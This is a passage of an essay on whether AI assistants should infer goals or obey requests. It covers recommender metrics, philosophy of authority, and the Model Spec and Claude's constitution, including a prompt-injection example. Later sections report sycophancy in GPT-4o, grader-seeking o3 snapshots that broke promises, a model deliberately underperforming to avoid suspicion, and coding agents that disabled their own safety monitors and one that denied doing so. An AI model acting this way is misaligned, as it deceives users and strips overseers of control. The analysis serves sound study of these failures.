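| Even more tempting (p = 0.75) | None, because the person stays away | 0 |

A platform that measures only time spent cannot distinguish the second row from the third, even though one change has made the person better off and the other worse off. If the platform keeps making videos more tempting, engagement climbs until the person suddenly quits.

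More tempting videos can leave a person better off if they are also better videos. Suppose that as p rises from 0, v rises by the same amount. The person is then best off when p is about 0.55, with visits of 6.2 videos and a benefit of 4.0. A platform that maximizes the length of visits would raise p to about 0.87, where visits last almost 12 videos and the benefit is zero.

Behavior can still be useful evidence under this model. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and opening it is also behavior. Milli and colleagues mention a 2024 method that uses when people return to a platform to judge whether its recommendations serve their deeper preferences. But choosing which behavior to trust this way assumes that the reflective self is the real one, which viewing data cannot confirm.

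### When conduct is the better guide

People also mislead themselves about what they want. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, analyzed four months of records from an online DVD rental company. Customers kept films they felt they should watch, such as documentaries, longer than films they simply wanted to watch, such as action movies. If they rented a worthy film before a fun one, they were more likely to return the fun one first. The increase was small, at 1.3 percentage points from a baseline of 12%, and the tendency to keep worthy films longer shrank as customers gained experience. An assistant that took the rental list at face value would slightly overestimate people's interest in documentaries.

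YouTube subscriptions may be a similar case. PPC Land quotes a YouTube director as saying that subscribers skip 90% of the uploads in their feed. Subscribing is a kind of request, but most people who subscribe to a cooking channel aren't asking to watch every recipe, so an assistant that played them all would be taking the request too literally.

Stated wishes can also be uninformed. Someone who has never seen a Korean thriller can't reliably say whether they would like one, and someone who asks for less politics may not know which posts the system counts as political. If the person who asked for less politics later watches posts in that category to the end and comes back for more, that is useful evidence about what the request meant.

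Finally, people leave many wishes unstated because stating them takes effort. In Mozilla's experiment, the one-click button appeared to double how often people gave feedback. Participants who gave feedback no more than 50 times did so 50 times per 1,000 videos with the button and 23 without it. In the sock-puppet study of YouTube, 44% of the 300 people surveyed didn't know that "Not interested" existed. Social Media Today predicts that most people will ignore Instagram's new controls even though they say they want more control. A system that relied only on explicit requests would have very little information about such people.

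Conduct and stated wishes can correct each other. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses passive behavior, such as watching, only as far as it predicts what people say they want. The few people who answer surveys thus help the system interpret everyone else's behavior. This is a sensible way to combine the two kinds of evidence, but it still treats a request as a source of information, which some philosophers think misunderstands what a request is.

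### A request as a reason

In *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011), the philosopher David Enoch distinguishes three ways one person can give another a reason to act. They can point out a reason that already existed, as when a friend mentions that a bridge is unsafe. They can change the circumstances, as when a grocer raises the price of milk, giving customers a reason to buy less. Or they can make a request and intend the request itself to be the reason. A goal-inferring assistant handles the first two easily. It can learn about a customer's taste from an order for regular coffee, and it can predict that the customer will be annoyed if it ignores the order. But the customer has also given it a reason in Enoch's third sense, simply by ordering.

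The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described two features of commands that evidence lacks. A command is *content-independent* because the commander intends it to be a reason whatever it requires. It is also *peremptory* because the commander intends it to end the listener's deliberation rather than become one more consideration. Joseph Raz developed the second idea in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) with the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator's decision is supposed to reflect the arguments on both sides, and once it is made, the parties should act on it rather than weigh it against those arguments. If they treated it only as an expert opinion, their dispute would remain unsettled.

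Raz argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons that apply to them by following it than by relying on their own judgment. Applied to an assistant whose only aim is to serve its user, this test resembles the rule in the off-switch game, where the assistant waits for a person only if that person is more reliable than it is. The user's authority would then fade as the assistant learned. But Raz later added an exception for matters that are more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. For example, an assistant would not be entitled to choose whom its user marries, even if it could predict better than the user who would make them happy.

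The law of consent gives refusals this kind of force. In 1979 an Ontario doctor treated Georgette Malette, who was unconscious after a car accident. She carried a card saying she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood under any circumstances. The doctor gave her a transfusion that may well have saved her life, and a court ordered him to pay her $20,000. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award, although the doctor argued he couldn't know whether the card still expressed her wishes.

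In cases like this, a doctor still has to infer whether the card belongs to the patient, whether she was competent when she signed it, and whether it covers the treatment. These inferences are about what she refused and whether the refusal is valid. If it is valid, the doctor cannot override it by predicting that she would be glad of the transfusion afterwards.

John Stuart Mill made a similar distinction in *On Liberty* (1859). If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, and the person is an adult who can think clearly, the bystander should warn them and let them decide. Philosophers now call the first intervention *soft paternalism*, because it protects people from uninformed or involuntary choices. *Hard paternalism* overrides an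 informed and voluntary choice for the person's own good. An assistant that corrects a slip of the tongue is practicing soft paternalism, while one that understands a refusal and overrides it to make the person happier is practicing hard paternalism.

### Can an assistant infer respect for requests?

Defenders of goal inference can reply that Russell defines preferences broadly enough to include caring whether others do as one asks. If people mind when a machine overrides them, the machine can learn this and take it into account.

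This works well in ordinary cases. For example, the coffee customer who misspeaks on 10% of days and has just said "regular" has a 32% chance of wanting it. If the right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and the customer loses d whenever the assistant pours something they didn't order, then decaf is worth 0.68 − d and regular 0.32. The assistant should therefore pour regular if d is more than about 0.36. It can also learn that some people hate being second-guessed, while others, like the couch potatoes in Maes's debate with Shneiderman, are happy to let software choose.

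The reply works less well for firm refusals. If the assistant is 99% sure that the customer would be better off with decaf, it obeys only if d is more than 0.98. The more confident it becomes, the more the person has to mind being overruled before their refusal counts. Malette's refusal didn't have to outweigh the benefit of the transfusion. Designers could make d so large that the assistant always obeys, but it would then be following instructions for those orders.

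The reply also makes the weight of a refusal depend on how the person feels about being overridden. Someone who has grown used to being ignored may no longer mind, and an assistant could cause this by ignoring them often enough. On Hart's and Raz's view, that person's refusal would carry as much weight as anyone else's.

The assistant also has to estimate d, and it can get this wrong in the same ways as it can any other preference. Suppose a platform had judged how much people care about control by how often they used its buttons. It would have reached very different answers with and without Mozilla's one-click version, although the people were much the same.

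Giving requests authority doesn't settle every case, because people make conflicting ones. A gambler may ask an app at noon to hide all betting content and ask for it back at midnight. Both requests are clear and come from the same adult. If the app always follows the latest request, it lets impulse override earlier decisions, but if it always follows the first, users can never change their minds. Someone therefore has to choose a rule for which requests are binding. Some gambling regulators, for example, let people exclude themselves from betting for a fixed period that they can't cut short.

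*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should be aligned with standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone a system affects should have a part in negotiating them. The paper questions whether preferences can represent human values adequately, since people's values may be impossible to rank on one scale and a theory of rational choice doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. For a video site, one such standard might be that a request to block a channel is final, while watch time can help rank everything else.

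This approach fits the way people treat doctors, lawyers and waiters, whose duties don't depend on an estimate of what each client would most prefer. Its weak point is that the standards have to be negotiated. Companies now mostly decide for themselves what their buttons do, and people who disagree about values may also disagree about the standards.

A defender of inference could accept the same rules for a different reason. If assistants often misjudge when to override a refusal, people will be better off on average if assistants never override one, much as Carey's faulty assistants did less harm when they had to obey every shutdown order. That argument holds only while assistants make enough mistakes. The Ontario court's reasoning does not depend on the assistant making mistakes, since the doctor was liable even though his treatment probably worked.

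## Language-model assistants: instructions, implied intent and permission

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude rely on people's behavior as evidence at two stages. During training, developers collect ratings from many people and adjust the model to produce more of what those people rate highly. In use, the finished model infers what one person means from their request. Misreading a request usually spoils one task, and the person can often correct it in the next message, but misreading a rating during training can change how the model responds to everyone.

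### How approval becomes a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains ChatGPT's models. OpenAI first trains a base model on examples of ideal responses written by people or other models. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

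A click on ChatGPT's thumbs-up button can serve as evidence of what users want. But people may click it because the answer was right, because it was friendly, or because it agreed with them, and the click doesn't show which. Random mistakes would cancel out over enough ratings, but a shared preference for agreement doesn't, and training on more ratings only reinforces it in the model.

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan. The main reward signal favors pointing out the flaw, but people give more thumbs-up to praise. With some illustrative numbers, the combined score depends on how much approval counts:

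| Response | Main signal | Thumbs-up rate | Score if approval counts for 40% | Score if approval counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Praise scores higher than criticism once approval counts for more than about 43% of the score. Training keeps pushing the model toward the higher-scoring response, so a small change in how much approval counts can reverse the model's behavior.

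### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. OpenAI finished releasing an update to it on Friday, April 25, 2025, and by Sunday it was clear that the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

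The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Based on an early assessment, OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI doesn't report a test that isolates the effect of the clicks.

The failure to catch the problem before release is easier to explain. OpenAI had tested the new model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between pairs of responses, and how much they used it. The results were good, but the test relied on people's approval, which the model had also partly learned from. OpenAI's other behavioral evaluations generally looked good too, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The only warning came from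 some expert testers, who thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because users liked the model.

OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its forum, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the same difficulty in video feeds. A person can enjoy praise for a business plan immediately but may need a year to find out that the plan was bad.

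OpenAI said afterwards that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly." It promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to hold back a model that behaves badly even if users seem to like it. Laidlaw and colleagues propose scoring conversations with a judge that knows the user's real goal. This would remove the incentive to flatter in training, but only for tasks where someone can write the goal down.

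### Learning what the grader wants

Sycophancy exploits a particular weakness in people's ratings. A model might also learn a more general habit of working out what its *grader*, the automated process that scores it in training, will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a helpful one behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what users want.

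The researchers therefore gave models different information about the grader by training two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred the opposite. In the second copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. If the first copy used the style its documents said the grader preferred in 80% of its programs, and the second copy used that style in 30%, the 50-point difference would show that the model followed the grader's preference over the users'.

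The documents had to describe the two parties as having conflicting wishes, because in preliminary trials that described only one party's wishes, models treated those wishes as evidence of what others wanted. This inference is often sensible. For example, a model that reads that graders reward a style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please users.

Højmark and colleagues tested four snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later snapshots sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a set of fictional EU laws. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The trend toward the grader was strong on some tests and uncertain on others.

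A further experiment replaced programming style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards task completion and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The models broke their promise this often:

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
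|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that honesty would score well, so it could have done well on an ordinary honesty test. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a different target: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. They attribute this to that model's training rather than to the measurement. The method also detected a change in models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one measure, this training raised the average shift toward the grader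 from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another.

The snapshots had no safety training, so these results don't describe the o3 that people used. But they show that training can lead a model to pursue a high score rather than fulfill the human wishes that the score is supposed to represent. Better inference about users doesn't help with this, because such a model may already infer exactly what they want.

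### Two sets of rules for reading a request

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should interpret requests. OpenAI (2025) released the version of its Model Spec described here on October 27, 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later revisions in December 2025 and on August 18, 2026, which mainly concern other matters, such as conversations with teenagers. Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (2026), with Askell and Carlsmith as lead authors, on January 21, 2026.

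| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Literal requests | Consider the intent and context as well as the wording | Helpfulness is not "naive instruction-following" |
| Implied goals | Use them to interpret instructions, not to start new projects | Care about people's "deep interests and intentions" |
| Unstated limits | Keep side effects small and reversible, and ask before a costly action if the instruction may be a mistake | Mostly use good judgment, within a few absolute limits |
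| Autonomy | Stay within a scope agreed with the user | Use judgment like an experienced professional, but never undermine legitimate human oversight |
| Who may instruct | OpenAI, then developers, then users | Anthropic, operators (businesses that build on Claude) and users, each with appropriate trust |

Neither company wants an assistant that only follows orders or one that does whatever it calculates to be best, but they differ in how much they leave to the model. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgment to rules because rules can't anticipate every situation. They accept that this makes the model less predictable, and they favor firm rules where mistakes would be severe or where people might try to manipulate the model. The customer at the coffee counter faced the same trade-off, because an assistant that inferred goals could correct slips but was harder to predict.

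OpenAI sorts its rules by how easily a person can change them. An implied wish can override a *guideline*. For example, if someone asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, it may swear even though the person didn't mention swearing. Some other defaults change only if a user or developer explicitly asks, and the highest rules don't change at all. A model can therefore infer freely about tone and style but needs an explicit request on more important matters.

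The Model Spec also gives the assistant something like a prior: without signs to the contrary, it should assume that a user's goals are similar to those of an average, reasonable person. The assistant can also choose an answer that works for several possible users. For example, if someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real, OpenAI's recommended reply avoids a plain no, in case a parent is listening with a child.

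Sometimes it is unclear who gave an instruction. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's email for private data and forward it to a stranger. The assistant should write the summary, point out the instruction, and ask whether the user meant it. By default, quoted text and the output of other software have no authority, so an assistant can use them as information without obeying them. OpenAI's October 2025 revision allows exceptions when treating software output as an instruction fits what the user intends.

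### How far an implied goal can go

An assistant that works out a user's larger goal may see many ways to advance it. If a user asks for advice about a quarrel with a colleague, the assistant can suggest how to approach the colleague, but OpenAI says it should never contact the colleague itself. The same rule would limit an assistant that watches a user's screen and notices an unanswered complaint. It could mention the complaint or offer a draft, but inferring that the user wants the matter settled wouldn't entitle it to send a reply.

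For longer tasks, the Model Spec calls for an agreed *scope of autonomy*. This covers which smaller goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop and check. If someone asks for a business trip to London, for example, the assistant should confirm the dates, the area for the hotel and a total budget before it books anything. Every scope also needs a time limit, after which the assistant stops until someone renews the scope. Any agents it passes work to must keep to the same scope.

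OpenAI requires an assistant to ask before doing anything outside the scope, without exception, however much the user seems likely to benefit. In Hart's terms, the scope is peremptory. The assistant may use its estimate of the user's goal to decide what to do within the scope, but no estimate, however strong, justifies going beyond it.

These rules still leave room for inference, because someone has to decide what the scope is. According to OpenAI's notes on the September 2025 revision, which introduced the rules, the user's agreement may be explicit or implicit. Requiring explicit agreement to everything would make an assistant tedious to use. But if agreement can be implicit, an assistant can unintentionally break the rule by inferring a permission that the user never meant to give.

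In its March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously. It reasons that if models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

Askell and Carlsmith give the model more room for moral judgment but make a firm exception for oversight. Claude should not undermine people with the proper authority when they tell it to stop, even if it is confident that they are wrong. It can still disagree, and it doesn't have to obey every user. The rule separates accepting a stop order from estimating what people want, much as Carey did with the faulty assistants. An assistant that followed it would keep deferring even after it had learned all it could about what people want.

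### Asking, assuming and leaving a way back

People often send a chatbot incomplete messages. They may paste in an error message without a question, or leave out the word "not". The Model Spec tells the assistant to make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask when necessary. It also tells the assistant to avoid trivial questions, and OpenAI gives a reason that Horvitz's thresholds for asking don't account for: if an assistant keeps asking people to confirm small steps, they may get used to approving everything without reading it. A later approval is then weak evidence that they agree.

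REVOIR outperformed a system that asked far more questions, so asking more doesn't guarantee a better result. An assistant may be able to infer more than it does by default, since GPT-4o did much better on the puzzle about colored gems when its prompt told it to work out the person's goal.

An assistant can also reduce the harm from a wrong guess by choosing an action that is easy to undo. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, OpenAI suggests offering to archive them instead. Suppose deleting an unwanted email is worth 1 and archiving it is worth 0.9, while deleting an email the user needs loses 20 and archiving it loses 0.5. If the assistant is 95% sure an email is unwanted, the expected value is −0.05 for deleting it and 0.83 for archiving it.

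An assistant asked to delete emails still needs the user's permission to archive them instead. Quietly archiving them would be a poor result for a user who wants them gone for privacy reasons. In OpenAI's example, the assistant describes the safer plan and asks whether it is acceptable.

### Permission that nobody gave

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its coding agents weakened the systems that monitor AI for misbehavior. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one happened on October 3 and the other was discovered on October 6. Both agents were doing routine engineering work, and both considered whether to keep the monitoring before weakening it.

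In the October 3 case, a researcher asked an agent to turn employees' Slack comments into test tasks and told it not to post anything on Slack while it searched. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that the agent later ran into a problem with the safety monitor. It first concluded that the ban on messages didn't cover automatic safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then changed its mind and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording, but no person received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that it hadn't posted any messages.

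In the other case, a user asked an agent to copy part of a system from an existing example without changing the user's own tools. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When it delegated the work to a subagent, it relaxed this instruction to keeping the monitoring "as appropriate" to the example. It and the subagent then took those words as permission to remove the monitor. The agent reported that the work was finished but didn't mention the removal. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

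Both agents could have made their mistakes without a sophisticated theory of the user's goals. In the Slack case, the agent took a ban on messages too literally and applied it to alerts, which the researcher almost certainly didn't have in mind. Asking why the researcher had given the instruction would have led to a better interpretation, which the agent had already found. An assistant can therefore exceed its authority by following an instruction too literally, as well as by departing from it.

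The other case shows how a limit can weaken as agents pass it on. If the agent that did the work saw only the words "as appropriate", its mistake is fairly understandable. The agent that chose those words had less excuse, because it had received a clear prohibition. The Model Spec's rule that delegated work must keep the original scope is meant to prevent limits from weakening in this way.

OpenAI gave neither incident its highest severity rating, and no automatic system stopped either agent. The company has also seen several cases of a monitored agent launching unmonitored software. These reports don't show how common such behavior is. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the agent that denied removing the monitor, it said in its safety overview that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's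 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehavior. Even with that improvement, Astra could still occasionally fail in serious ways. OpenAI also acknowledges in Astra's system card that models' awareness of being tested limits what such evaluations can show.

### Misreading the user or disregarding the user

An agent that exceeds its permission may have misunderstood what the person wanted, or it may have understood and gone ahead anyway. Clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding, but they may have no effect on an agent that knowingly disregards what the person wanted.

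Sometimes a model clearly disregards a user's request. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late snapshot of o3 for an odd number. The model also saw data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers, and it explicitly set the request aside to satisfy the grader. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, so it shows that such disregard occurs but not how often.

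Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model describes a case in which the model obtained the correct answers to a task without authorization. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." If the model had believed it had permission, it would have had no need to hide what it had done. It probably predicted people's reactions accurately, and it used that prediction to avoid being caught.

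OpenAI reported that another of its models, which it was using internally, sometimes completed tasks by getting around its instructions and restrictions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, considers it obvious that users wouldn't want this, and similarly compares the model to a genie that knows what people want but doesn't care. OpenAI paused its internal use of the model to build new safeguards.

The October cases are harder to classify. Both agents thought about whether the monitoring should stay, so they had noticed the conflict, but they may not have known they were doing wrong. They may have talked themselves into a convenient reading of the rule, as people do. Leaving the change out of the final report could be concealment or a poor summary. The false denial is the strongest sign of something worse than a misreading, because the user's question was clear, but the agent might have lost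 track of what had happened in work it had delegated.

ABC News reports that OpenAI thinks the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too stubbornly. The company says it doesn't yet have a "satisfying explanation". It wants to find out whether the models fail to understand why monitoring matters or have a particular tendency to evade it. According to Zorz, it plans to use pairs of tests, rerun agents many times from the same point, and examine the models' internal activity.

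A useful test might give an agent the same copying task twice, with a safety monitor missing from one example and a harmless component missing from the other. If the agent removed both equally often, it would probably be copying too faithfully, whereas removing the monitor much more often would suggest a tendency to avoid oversight. Another test is to state the limit plainly. In the shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, doing so nearly eliminated resistance in o3 and GPT-5 but not in Grok 4. Misunderstanding could explain much of the resistance in o3 and GPT-5, but it would not explain well the resistance that remained in Grok 4.

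Such tests are less reliable when models recognize them. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognized a choice between users and graders as a test. One concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Without its written reasoning, its behavior would have looked like respect for users.

OpenAI has acted before learning which explanation is right. It has updated an automatic reviewer, which all internal users of its coding agents must use, to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work and to automatically shut down any work that falls short. These measures apply whether an agent misread its instructions or ignored them, and they don't rely on the agent to judge whether it has permission.
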